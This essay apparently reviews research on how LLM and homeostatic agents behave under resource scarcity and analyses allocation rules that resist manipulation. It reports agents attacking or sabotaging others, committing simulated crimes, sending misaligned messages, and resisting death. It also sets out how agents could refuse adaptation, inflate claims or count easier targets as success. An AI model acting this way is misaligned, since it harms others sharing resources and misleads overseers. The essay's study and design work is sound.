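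Masumori and Ikegami take the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct that models learn from human writing. Another of their experiments makes this less convincing. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that the poison was deadly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of the energy trials, obeyed every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never attacked, obeyed in a third of trials. If one instinct explained both behaviours, the models that attacked should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o fits that pattern, but the two Gemini models do not.

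The set-up also made attacking easy. An agent could attack and move in the same step, the rules listed no energy cost for attacking, and nothing else on the grid could prolong its life. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a similar worry about tests in which models resist shutdown. When a harmful action is the only way to preserve the goal, the model may just be doing the task it was given.

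An attack could only delay death, from about 20 steps to about 40 for an agent that stayed still. Many pairs instead searched for food together until both died. Searching used energy twice as fast as staying still, so they died sooner. They had no way of knowing that there was no food to find, but a mouse in torpor does the opposite, staying still to save energy.

Some models also attacked when there was food. In a larger world with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked too. Once they had plenty, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled in the areas with food, as a homeostatic agent would, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. A language model without an explicit set point may therefore behave as if it has had enough, but a designer can't rely on this.

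### Paying to think

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself use up energy. Their five agents ran on small open models, with about 4 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Whenever an agent wrote something, it paid

energy = 0.015 × tokens × √size,

where a token is a word or part of a word and size is in billions of parameters. Writing 1,000 tokens took 30 units of energy from a 4-billion model and 45 from a 9-billion one.

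Each day, every agent could attempt one job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs were exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solved the same job split the reward. An agent with no energy left shut down until another agent donated some. The agents had instructions to survive and to maximize either their own energy or the group's total, so they were maximizers rather than homeostatic agents.

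Hansen and colleagues created scarcity by cutting the number of jobs from 12 a day to 6. The table shows how many days out of 30 each agent stayed active, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group energy, 12 jobs | Group energy, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
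| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

Cutting the number of jobs mostly hurt the 8-billion-parameter model and barely hurt the three small models. The largest model lasted longer with fewer jobs when it was working for itself, but the results varied so much between runs that this may be chance.

The group had no collective shortage, because six jobs are still enough for five agents that can each attempt one a day. Solving the five best-paid jobs would earn the agents 2,800 units a day, and together they used only about 1,070. The larger models ran out because they produced long reasoning and then failed too many questions. Two or more agents did choose the same job more often, 17.2 times per run compared with 12.8 when each worked for itself.

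The agents also used slightly less energy when there were fewer jobs, averaging 16.5 fewer units a day when working for themselves and 18.5 fewer when working for the group. Most of the saving came from spending less energy on deciding what to do. Hansen and colleagues suggest this happened simply because a shorter list of jobs takes less thought, though the drop may look like a response to scarcity.

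They tested sabotage separately, with all 12 jobs available. For 10 units, an agent could make one job worthless to everyone. Only the 8-billion model did so, four times, and only when working for itself. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage used up a turn in which the agent could have earned up to 800 units, and gave it nothing in return. In Masumori and Ikegami's trials, an attack took no turn and gave the attacker the victim's energy. A fair test of whether scarcity makes agents hostile would need jobs to be scarce and sabotage to benefit the agent that commits it.

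The agents also showed subtler signs of self-interest. They could recommend jobs to each other before choosing. When working for themselves, they more often steered several others towards the same job while avoiding it, and some asked for donations.

### Generosity that used up the group's energy

Agents working for themselves almost never donated. With a shared objective, Gemma4-E4B spent 29 per cent of its turns donating, and nearly all donations went to the two largest models. The donations kept the larger models going for longer, but Gemma4-E4B ran out of energy in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one. Neither model ran out when agents worked for themselves.

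The donations were also a poor way to raise the group's total energy. The largest model earned only 0.36 units for each unit it used, so the group lost most of the energy donated to it. With 12 jobs and a shared objective, none of the five agents earned as much energy as it used.

The donors seem to have been rescuing agents that had shut down rather than evening out the energy between them. When Hansen and colleagues charged every model the same amount per token, no agents shut down and none donated. The pattern is close to Pihlakas's "negative utility monster", but spread over a group, because the agents that could never meet their needs absorbed what the others could spare. Willingness to share is therefore not enough for the four agents with 28 units. They would also need to reduce how much the agent with the greatest need uses, or decide when to stop giving it energy.

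### What 2026 models add

Researchers do not seem to have published a test of a 2026 flagship model that varied only the severity of a shortage. The closest is Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, in which agents lived in a simulated society for up to 15 days and had to earn energy to survive. Agents could also die if their council voted for it, according to Euronews (2026). The company ran separate worlds on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and one on a mixture of models.

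In a representative run, the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes. The Grok agents committed 183 in about four days, by which time they had all died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two, but they all died within seven days because, according to Fortune (2026), they "forgot to prioritize their own survival". Low conflict alone is therefore a poor measure of success, including for agents with adjustable set points. Emergence AI reports that each world behaved similarly when repeated. Every world had the same rules, so the differences between them show the effect of the model, not of scarcity.

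*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports one of the few experiments on consumption rates, though with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sixteen agents could gather food, trade, fight or train, and each used a fixed amount of food per turn. Pasichnyk varied scarcity by changing that amount between runs.

| Food used per agent per turn | Completed trades | Attacks | Turns played | Survivors |
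|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 1 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks at medium pressure, but every level except the lowest was run only once, so the jump to 29 trades could be a fluke. The fall in the number of attacks is also misleading, because agents that die early have fewer chances to fight. Attacks made up about 12 or 13 per cent of all actions at the lowest consumption rate and about 9 per cent at the highest, so the deeper shortage killed the agents faster without making each of them more aggressive.

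Even in the mildest run, the agents together needed more food than grew back. Eight food sites each regrew 3 units a turn, or 24 in all, while 16 agents needed 2 units each, or 32 in all. This shortage may be why the fighting continued when the agents needed less. An adjustment that narrows a shortage without closing it could keep agents alive longer but still leave them fighting.

Scarcity may also affect honesty. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that trading agents' odds of sending a misaligned message were 58 per cent higher when their stock was low. But AI judges decided which messages counted as misaligned, and when three judges labelled them together, the increase fell to 10 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. It is also unclear whether agents with little stock misstated things to get more or just checked their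 facts less carefully.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let agents that shared a resource propose, vote on and live under their own laws. Self-government raised the chance that the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points when the resource was abundant, but gave no advantage when scarcity was severe enough to be fatal. The whole community could then survive only by living off earlier savings or reducing demand, as with the four agents and their 28 units. The agents sometimes exiled others or sacrificed themselves, and how readily they did so depended on the degree of scarcity and on one sentence of framing, much as a single sentence seemed to change GPT-4o's behaviour. They were much less inclined to exile anyone when a stock of resources had been built up beforehand.

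### Sharing between agents with fixed set points

Pihlakas tested whether two agents could take turns at a food tile that never ran out. Handwritten rules scored 41.5 and random movement −87.5. When the layout changed between episodes, none of the learning algorithms scored above −81. GPT-4o-mini scored 11.4 in its single trial. It had completely failed to stop eating when full in another test, but the sharing test had no penalty for eating too much, which probably helped.

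These scores combine cooperation with hunger and movement, so they don't show that the learning algorithms were greedy. An agent that cannot find the tile also scores badly. When the layout stayed the same, one algorithm's score rose to −3.6 in its best configuration, which suggests that finding the food was much of the difficulty.

In another of Pihlakas's tests, a single agent could create its own shortage, because its food regrew more slowly when little was left and not at all once it was gone. An agent that moved at random scored 9.0, better than every learning algorithm, GPT-4o-mini and the handwritten rules. It was slow to find the food, which gave the food time to spread.

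*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a way to make homeostatic agents share without changing their set points. In the simplest experiment, one agent controlled the food and its partner could do nothing. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at every step. The first agent could eat or pass food to its partner. The run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

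An agent that cared only about its own energy did not learn to share. Letting it observe its partner's energy made no difference. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of its partner's drive to its own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

Low energy adds about 2.9 to an agent's own drive, so when the agent and its partner are both low on energy, the agent gains about 2.9 by eating and about 1.5 by passing food. It therefore has reason to feed itself first and its partner next. An agent with this coupling that could also observe its partner's energy gave food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

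In a harder version, the agent had to carry food along a corridor and infer its partner's energy from an outward display, like a facial expression. It learned to read this display by studying its own display. Pairs lasted about 360 steps when the agent could only read its partner's state, and 2,100 to 2,800 when the partner's drive also counted towards the agent's own drive. But both agents produced displays by the same fixed rule, so neither could exaggerate its hunger, which wouldn't be guaranteed with agents from different companies.

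Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that coupling may not have to be built in. They expect a vulnerable agent that plans far ahead to learn to protect others, because their survival keeps its own options open. They concede that agents may restrict one another when they treat the situation as zero-sum, though they think this often backfires. Yoshida and Man's results don't settle whether this argument is right, because the partner in their experiments had no way to repay the food. The argument is weakest in a collective shortage, when anything one agent keeps is unavailable to the others.

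Food never ran out in Yoshida and Man's simplest experiment, so an agent that shared lost a turn but did not go short of food. The four agents with 28 units do not have enough for everyone. Suppose each is 3 units short and one can take food from another. Without coupling, it would take 3 units. With a coupling weight of 0.5, it minimizes its own squared deficit plus half of the other agent's. Taking 1 unit lowers its own squared deficit from 9 to 4 and raises half of the other's from 4.5 to 8, so the total falls from 13.5 to 12. A second unit would bring the total back to 13.5, so it stops at one. It would take nothing only with a weight of 1, which counts the other's deficit as fully as its own.

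Coupling would therefore reduce theft within the group, but each of the four agents would still be 3 units short. It would also increase the amount an agent has a reason to take from an outsider from 3 units to 12, because the agent would pass on 9 to the other three. To prevent this, the designer would have to extend the coupling to everyone the agents could take from, including people.

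## Would lower set points remove the reasons for conflict?

Lower set points can end a shortage only if they add up to no more than the supply. The four agents that share 28 units have set points that total 40. If each agent's floor is 60 per cent of its original set point, the set points can fall to 2.4, 4.8, 7.2 and 9.6, which total 24, or 4 units less than the supply. If the floors are at 80 per cent, the set points can fall only to 3.2, 6.4, 9.6 and 12.8. These total 32, which is 4 units more than the supply, so at least one agent has to get less than its floor. The supply can cover every agent's floor only if the floors are at 70 per cent or lower, because 28 is 70 per cent of 40.

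The condition has to hold even when the number of agents changes. Suppose the floors are at 60 per cent and all four agents go down to them. An owner who notices 4 spare units may start a fifth agent to use them, and then the group has no room left for a further fall in supply. *Intergroup conflict*, a review of many species, describes a similar process in nature, in which groups that cooperate well grow larger, need more food and territory, and so create their own shortages. A designer who relies on lower set points therefore also has to limit how many agents draw on the supply.

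If the condition holds and every agent adapts fully, no agent wants what another has. But agents may adapt only partly, or some may not adapt at all.

### A fight over one unit

Economists often model a fight over a prize as a Tullock contest. Each side spends resources to try to win, and neither gets them back. A side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, so an agent that spends 3 against an opponent's 1 has a three-in-four chance of winning. If two robots want the same charging slot, their spending might be the charge they use up by arriving early and waiting.

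An agent that values the prize at *v* and spends *x* against an opponent's *y* can expect to gain

*v* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

When two of the four agents are each 3 units short, one more unit would lower either agent's squared deficit from 9 to 4, so each values it at 5. Spending is measured in the same units as this value. Each agent then spends 1.25 and can expect a net gain of 1.25. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. If one agent cut its spending to 1, its expected net gain would fall to 1.22, and raising it to 1.5 would lower the gain to 1.23.

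If both agents lower their set points by 2, each is only 1 unit short. The extra unit is now worth 1 to each of them, and each spends 0.25.

*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives the formula for unequal opponents, as part of a study of how a coordinator could steer its team by changing how much each member values a prize. When two agents value the prize at *v* and *w*, and spending is equally costly for both, the first spends *v*²*w* ÷ (*v* + *w*)² and wins with probability *v* ÷ (*v* + *w*).

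| Which agents adapt | Value of the unit to each | Spending by each | Total spending | Chance of winning | Expected gain if the unit is really worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 and 5 | 1.25 and 1.25 | 2.5 | 50% and 50% | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| Only the second | 5 and 1 | 0.69 and 0.14 | 0.83 | 83% and 17% | 3.47 and 0.69 |
| Both | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% and 50% | 2.25 and 2.25 |

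When both agents adapt, they waste a fifth as much on fighting and their chances stay equal. They would find it hard to negotiate the same result. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) shows that players in contests of this kind cannot collude to reduce their effort. If both promised to spend 0.25 while still valuing the unit at 5, either could gain by breaking the promise. Lower set points avoid this problem because neither agent then wants to spend more.

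When only one agent adapts, it wins only one time in six. Total spending on the fight still falls by two thirds, largely because the adapting agent has mostly given up competing.

Whether that matters depends on what the agent has given up. The last column of the table shows the gains if the adapting agent still needs the unit as much as before and has only stopped wanting it. By that measure it gains 0.69, compared with 1.25 if it had kept its set point, while its opponent's gain almost triples. Both agents do better when both adapt than when neither does. But each agent does better by keeping its own set point, whatever the other does.

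### One holdout among four

All four agents are 3 units short under the division that does the least harm, so each values an extra unit at 5. We can use Díaz-García and colleagues' general formula to work out what happens as more of them lower their set points by 2.

| Agents that adapt | Total spending on one unit | Each adapting agent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | – |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0% |
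| 2 | 2.5 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 25% |

If only one or two agents adapt, they don't fight, because competing with opponents who value the unit at 5 isn't worth the effort to an agent that values it at 1. The remaining agents fight over the unit much as they would if the adapting agents weren't there. The total effort put into fighting drops most when the third agent adapts, because the last agent then has no rival that values the unit as highly. A small minority of adapting agents would therefore do little to reduce fighting in the group and would lose every contest they might have entered.

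The model leaves out fights that are not over the resource. In Khan's simulation, for example, an attack is a hostile form of social contact and gains the attacker no food. A lower energy set point makes an animal seek social contact sooner, so a stressed animal could attack more often, unless the lower set point also keeps it from becoming stressed.

### Nothing left to lose

The squared deficit implies that the last missing unit hardly matters, since one more unit is worth 1 to an agent that is 1 short and 5 to an agent that is 3 short. This makes sense if the last unit is only part of a comfortable margin, but not if the agent needs it to keep running.

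Behavioural ecologists have studied that situation in hungry animals. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of energy to survive a winter night. It can feed at a safe spot that always gives 5 units, or at a risky one that gives either 10 or nothing, with equal chances. A bird with 6 units should choose the safe spot, because it will then have 11. A bird with only 4 units would reach 9 there and die, so it should gamble. Under this energy-budget rule, an animal should avoid risk when its expected intake covers its needs and seek risk when it does not.

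The idea goes back to experiments by Caraco and colleagues, described in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder with a fixed number of seeds and one with a varying number but the same average. They preferred the fixed feeder when they had plenty of energy and the varying one when they were short of it. The logic of the rule is sound, but according to *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, an extensive literature gives it only weak support. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky food patches when food was easy to reach. When it was not, they were indifferent to risk, but they never preferred the risky patches.

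De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, apply the same logic to theft. Agents in their model can work alone, which leaves their resources unchanged, or cooperate, which gains 0.2 units if nobody in the group steals. They can also steal, which gains 5 units two times in three and loses 10 units otherwise, so the average gain is zero. An agent receives a heavy penalty at every step when its resources are below a critical level of 0.

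An agent at −3 stays there if it works alone and reaches −2.8 if it cooperates. If it steals, it has a two-in-three chance of reaching 2 and escaping the penalty, so stealing is its best choice. Doubling the punishment to 20 units makes theft a net loss on average, but theft is still the best choice for a desperate agent, because any other choice leaves it below the critical level.

A few desperate agents can stop a whole population from cooperating. De Courson and Nettle simulated populations of 500 agents with an average of 5.5 units of resources each. When resources were spread fairly evenly (a standard deviation of 3), nearly all the agents ended up cooperating. With a standard deviation of 4, cooperation died out because agents with enough resources stopped trusting the others and worked alone. About one thief in ten at the start was enough to cause this. On this model, a designer should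 worry less about the group's total deficit than about how many agents are below their critical levels.

### A lower target or a lower need?

A lower set point does not necessarily change an agent's critical level. If the bird with 4 units lowers its target for the night from 10 to 9, it will stop gambling and feed at the safe spot. It will reach its target but still die, because the gamble was its only chance of survival. If it instead lets its body cool so that the night takes only 8 units, it will also stop gambling, but the safe spot will give it enough to survive.

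*Fatness and fitness*, a model of how much energy an animal should store, shows that starvation becomes rapidly more common as the set point drops if the animal's energy needs stay the same.

In humans, the consequences of falling below a threshold seem to matter more than the threshold itself. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) reports four online experiments with 1,000 British and American adults, who played for points worth money. In the third, players could cooperate for a gain of 5 points, work alone for nothing, or try to steal, which was equally likely to gain 10 points or lose at least 15. Some players lost 20 cents for every round they spent below 200 points, and their odds of stealing were 3.3 times as high below that threshold as above it. For players without this penalty, being below 200 points made no difference. In an earlier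 experiment, falling below the threshold raised stealing somewhat even without a penalty, perhaps because those players had lost points since the start or wanted revenge.

Radkani and colleagues did not find the indifference to punishment that De Courson and Nettle's model predicts. Harsher punishment seemed to reduce stealing a little, though the evidence was weak, and it deterred players who faced the penalty no less than those who didn't.

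Outside the laboratory, risk taking may depend more on how insecure people feel than on their measured finances. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, surveyed 472 French and British adults over a year. They asked people to choose between a guaranteed sum and a 50 per cent chance of €800. As people felt less secure about their money, home and job, they took fewer risks, but risk taking rose again among the least secure 4 per cent or so. The researchers found no such clear pattern when they compared people's incomes with their unavoidable bills. This may be because people know things about their finances that those figures leave out, such as their savings, or because anxious people both feel poorer and gamble more. The gambles were hypothetical, and participants had no chance to steal.

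For an artificial agent, the answer depends on its design. An agent rewarded only for reducing its drive has no reason to seek more than its set point, so lowering the set point will make it peaceful, even if it can no longer do its job. An agent that also has a task to complete, and can predict that 9 units of the resource will not be enough, still has a reason to take one more, whatever its set point. Most of today's language-model agents are closer to this second kind. A lower set point will make such an agent peaceful only if someone also makes its task smaller.

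### Needs that belong to someone else

Unlike a torpid mouse, most artificial agents work for someone, which limits how far their set points should fall. Suppose an agent has a set point of 12 units of computing time a day. It keeps 2 as a margin, uses 4 to tidy old records, and uses 6 to answer urgent requests from a hospital. It can give up the margin without harm and put off the records for a while, but cutting into the last 6 units would make the hospital wait. Its floor should therefore be 6 units, or half its set point. Another agent with the same set point might need 11 units for urgent work and so have a floor of 92 per cent. A single percentage for all agents would be too high for the first or too low for the second.

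Postponing work can also postpone the conflict. If the agent puts off 4 units of work a day for ten days, it has a backlog of 40 units when the shortage ends. It then seeks more than its original 12 units a day until it catches up, as do the other agents that waited. A bird that abandons its nest in a storm has no such backlog, because it doesn't raise the lost chicks later. To get the same relief, a designer would have to let agents cancel some work.

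Users whose requests go unanswered may also send them again, give them to a second agent or start a new agent. Total demand would then stay the same or grow, even though the first agent's set point had fallen.

### Fear of the next shortage

In *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* (De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann, 2022), people attacked others because of what they might lose later, whereas the analysis so far assumes that agents fight because they are short now. The main experiment put 210 people into groups of three, with one group attacking and another defending in each contest. Each person had 20 experimental euros a round and could keep them or spend them on the contest. If the attackers spent more in total, they took whatever the defenders had kept.

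In some rounds, the attackers faced a 40 per cent chance of losing the money they had not spent. Their average spending on attacks rose from 7.8 to 11.0 euros. It was already higher in the first round, before anyone had lost anything. Attackers under threat won 76 per cent of contests, compared with 39 per cent otherwise, but ended up poorer.

De Dreu and colleagues think that solidarity within the group explains part of the increase. Self-interest alone may explain it, because money that might disappear is worth less to keep. By their published figures, selfish players should have raised their spending from 5.4 to 10.3 euros, a bigger rise than the one observed. A second experiment offers better evidence of solidarity. Attackers who faced only a 20 per cent risk, but whose partners faced 40 and 60 per cent, spent more than attackers in groups where everyone faced 40 per cent. Something similar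 could happen among agents that count each other's drives as partly their own, because this gives them more reason to take from outsiders.

Adding the same risk to the contest between two agents makes them spend more. If each stands to lose 40 per cent of whatever it doesn't spend, but can safely keep the prize, spending a unit leaves it only 0.6 units worse off. With the prize worth 5, each agent now spends 2.08 instead of 1.25. Lowering both set points by 2 still reduces spending, to 0.42, but this assumes the agents accept the lower set points while they expect to lose what they hold. If they respond by hoarding, as some animals do, their set points for reserves rise, and an agent that wants 3 more units in store will again value the next one at 5.

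Evidence from whole societies also suggests that fear of future shortage contributes to conflict. *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (Ember and Ember, 1992) compared many societies and found that a history of unpredictable natural disasters strongly predicted more war. Ember and Ember suggest that people, especially in societies without a state, go to war to protect themselves against future disasters by taking their enemies' resources. The study shows a correlation, and disasters could lead to war in other ways. Still, it fits the experiment, and together they suggest that lowering agents' set points for current intake will not bring peace unless the agents also trust their future supply.

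Lower set points would also leave reputation as a motive for conflict. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* presents a model in which people use violence to signal toughness, which makes them less likely to be exploited. Artificial agents that remember each other's behaviour could have the same incentive. In the two-agent contest, an agent loses less by fighting an opponent that has adapted, and beats it more easily. To avoid looking like an easy target, an agent might therefore fight for a unit it doesn't need.

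### When the floors exceed the supply

With floors at 80 per cent, the four agents need at least 32 units and have 28. If only the squared deficit matters, the best response is to leave each agent 1 unit below its floor, for a total loss of 4. Giving one agent nothing would be far worse, since even the agent with a floor of 6.4, for example, would have a squared deficit of 41.

The answer reverses if a floor marks the point at which an agent stops working properly. De Courson and colleagues use a curve that is nearly flat far below the critical level, steep around it and gently rising above it:

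benefit = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) + *x* ÷ 50,

where *x* is how far the agent is above its critical level, and the second term applies only when *x* is positive. On this curve, the next unit is worth 0.23 to an agent that is 1 short of its critical level and only 0.07 to an agent that is 3 short.

If all four agents are 1 unit below their floors, each has a benefit of 0.27, for a total of 1.08. If the agent with a floor of 6.4 gets nothing, the other three can reach their floors with 25.6 units and share the remaining 2.4. Each of the three then has a benefit of 0.71, for a total of 2.12, almost twice as much. This is triage, or giving up on one agent so that the others can function. Cutting off the smallest agent would not be enough, since the other three need 28.8 units and only 28 are available. If the curve is less steep, so that service gets worse gradually as an agent falls below its floor,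 spreading the shortage may still be better.

Triage leaves one agent desperate, and De Courson and Nettle's model predicts that a desperate agent will steal. If the designer can safely switch that agent off, it can't steal. If it has to stay on, a reliable promise of recovery may help. In the same model, agents whose fortunes are very likely to improve anyway tolerate much lower resources before they steal, but a weaker chance of improvement makes little difference. A fixed date for the agent's next supply should therefore work better than a vague promise of one.

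The three larger agents could also take turns switching off, each for one day in three, which leaves enough for the others to reach their floors every day. If the resource can be stored, as electricity can, the larger agents could switch off less often. In eight days the agents receive 224 units, exactly what all four need to run at their floors for seven days, so they could all switch off on the eighth. Computing time can't be stored, so one of the larger agents would have to be off every day. Either arrangement works only if an agent's duties can wait while it is off and restarting uses less than the pause saves.

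## How could agents profit by refusing or faking adaptation?

An agent can exploit a shortage in three ways while others adapt. It can refuse to lower its set point. It can inflate its set point before the shortage, so that a percentage cut only returns it to its original level. Or it can lower its set point and count meeting the easier target as success, even though it hasn't done its work. Refusing and inflating get it more of the resource. Lowering the set point only improves its score, but a learning agent has an incentive to do that.

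Suppose the four agents that share 28 units lower their set points by equal amounts until the total fits the supply, which leaves them with 1, 5, 9 and 13. If the largest agent instead keeps its set point of 16 and takes 16 units, only 12 remain for the other three, which want 24. They lower their set points by 4 each, to 0, 4 and 8. The refuser gains 3 units and each of the others loses 1. The others follow a rule that responds to any shortage, whatever its cause, so they automatically give up units to the refuser. If the agents fight over a unit instead, the refuser usually wins the fight too.

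Adapting slowly works almost as well as refusing to adapt. Suppose three agents lower their set points each day by a quarter of the remaining gap, and the fourth by an eighth. An observer would see all four adapting, and the gap would still close, but the slow agent would give up only 1.7 units while each of the others gave up 3.4.

### Claiming more than you want

An agent can avoid a percentage cut by overstating what it wants, although such a cut looks fair and is easy to apply. Suppose four agents want 40 units in total and the supply is 28, or 70 per cent of that. An agent that wants 8 units then gets 5.6. If it claims to want 12.8, the claims add up to 44.8, the supply covers 62.5 per cent of them, and the agent gets exactly 8. The 2.4 units it gains come from the other three agents.

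If all four agents raise their claims by 60 per cent, each gets what it got before. But an agent that stays honest while the others exaggerate gets less than before, so even an agent with no wish to cheat has a reason to join in. Suppose no agent may claim more than 100 units. The claims can settle at 50, 100, 100 and 100. The supply covers 8 per cent of these claims, so the agents get 4, 8, 8 and 8 units. The two smaller agents then have what they want and the two larger ones can't claim any more, which leaves the claims almost useless as a measure of need.

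Other ways of dividing the supply have the same weakness.

| How the 28 units are divided | Everyone honest | One agent lies | Result of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal deficits | 1, 5, 9, 13 | The agent that wants 8 claims 12 | 0, 8, 8, 12 |
| Same percentage of each claim | 2.8, 5.6, 8.4, 11.2 | The agent that wants 8 claims 12.8 | 2.5, 8, 7.5, 10 |
| Smallest claims first | 4, 8, 12, 4 | The agent that wants 16 claims 11 | 4, 8, 5, 11 |
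| Claims up to a common cap | 4, 8, 8, 8 | The agent that wants 16 claims 100 | 4, 8, 8, 8 |

Giving every agent an equal deficit does the least harm when all of them are honest, but it is even easier to exploit than the percentage cut. An agent can get its 8 units with a smaller lie, and that lie leaves the smallest agent with nothing. If the smallest claims are filled first, an agent can cheat by understating its claim to be served sooner.

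### A rule that lying can't beat

The last row of the table is the uniform rule, which gives all agents what they claim up to a common cap. The calculation of the cap starts with equal shares of 7. The smallest agent wants only 4, which frees 3 units, so the other three can have 8 each. This satisfies the agent that wants 8, and the agents that want 12 and 16 stop at the cap. The agents get the same amounts as they did after the race to exaggerate, but none of them has to lie.

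The agent that wants 16 can't improve on its 8 units. A claim of 100 still gets it 8, because its honest claim was already above the cap, and a claim of 6 gets it 6. If it claims so little that there appears to be a surplus, the rule gives the smallest claimants more than they asked for. A claim of 2, for example, brings the total claims to 26, and the rule raises the agent's share to 4, which is still worse than 8.

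Sprumont (1991) proved in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* that this is the only rule with three properties: no agent gains by misreporting, no agent gets more than it wants while others go short (or less than it wants when there is plenty), and the result doesn't depend on which agent is which. Giving everyone 7 units whatever they claim also makes lying pointless, but it gives the smallest agent 3 units it doesn't want. Serving agents in a fixed order makes lying pointless too, but an agent's share can then depend on its place in the queue.

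### What the rule assumes and who pays for it

Sprumont assumes that each agent has one preferred amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it on either side. Homeostatic agents fit this assumption unusually well. The cap also restrains a maximizer, which doesn't fit it. If a maximizer claims a million units, it still gets 8, like its neighbours.

The agents must also share a single resource that can be divided into any amounts. If they share both electricity and computing time, a designer can apply the rule to each separately, and agents still won't gain by lying. But according to *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025), the result can be wasteful. Two agents that want plenty of both resources each get half of both, even if one would trade some electricity for more computing time.

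An owner can also get more under this rule by splitting one agent into several. If the owner of the agent that wants 16 splits it into two that want 8 each, the cap falls to 6 and the pair gets 12 units instead of 8. To prevent this, someone has to check who owns each agent and set the cap per owner.

Agents can also get around the rule through side deals. Without them, even groups may be unable to cheat. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (2026) cites a proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that, under a generalization of the uniform rule, no coalition can misreport so that one member gains and none loses. But the proof doesn't cover trades made after the rule has divided the supply. If the smallest agent claims 7 units instead of 4, every agent gets 7. The smallest can then sell its 3 spare units to the largest, which ends up with 10. Both gain, and the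 other two agents lose a unit each.

The rule mainly disadvantages agents whose needs really are large. De Frutos and Massó (1995), in *More on the Uniform Allocation Rule*, show that it picks the most equal of all the efficient divisions. It equalizes the amount each agent receives, not the hardship each suffers. The two smaller agents get everything they want while the largest gets half. If the largest agent needs 11 units for a hospital's urgent requests, the rule treats it the same as an agent that just likes a big margin. Because the rule resists exaggeration by ignoring all claims above the cap, it also ignores genuine need above it.

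A designer could soften this by giving every agent its floor first and applying the rule to whatever is left. With floors at 60 per cent of the original set points, the floors use 24 units and each agent gets 1 more, so the largest ends up with 10.6. But agents would then gain by exaggerating their floors, since each extra unit claimed brings three quarters of a unit. Somebody outside the group would have to verify the floors, which seems worth the trouble where only a few agents do vital work.

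### When agents help themselves

The uniform rule needs someone to hand out the supply. Computers on the internet have long shared its links without anyone assigning them shares, so their history shows what happens when adaptation is voluntary.

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, worked out how senders can reach equal shares of a network's capacity without knowing anything about each other. The only feedback they get is a single bit, set by the network in the data passing through it, that indicates whether the network is overloaded. Every sender adds a fixed amount to its rate until the network is overloaded, and then all senders cut their rates by the same percentage.

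Suppose a link can carry 28 units and two senders start at 4 and 20. Each adds 1 unit at a time until the link overloads at 7 and 23, and then both halve their rates, to 3.5 and 11.5. Adding equal amounts doesn't change the difference between them, but each halving cuts it in half, from 16 to 8, then 4, then 2. Chiu and Jain show that this converges on an efficient and equal division from any starting point. They assume that all senders obey the overload signal and that all receive the same signal simultaneously. Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, call the assumption of a simultaneous, identical signal unrealistic. If the larger sender ignored the signal and stayed at 20, the smaller would keep climbing to about 8 and halving its rate.

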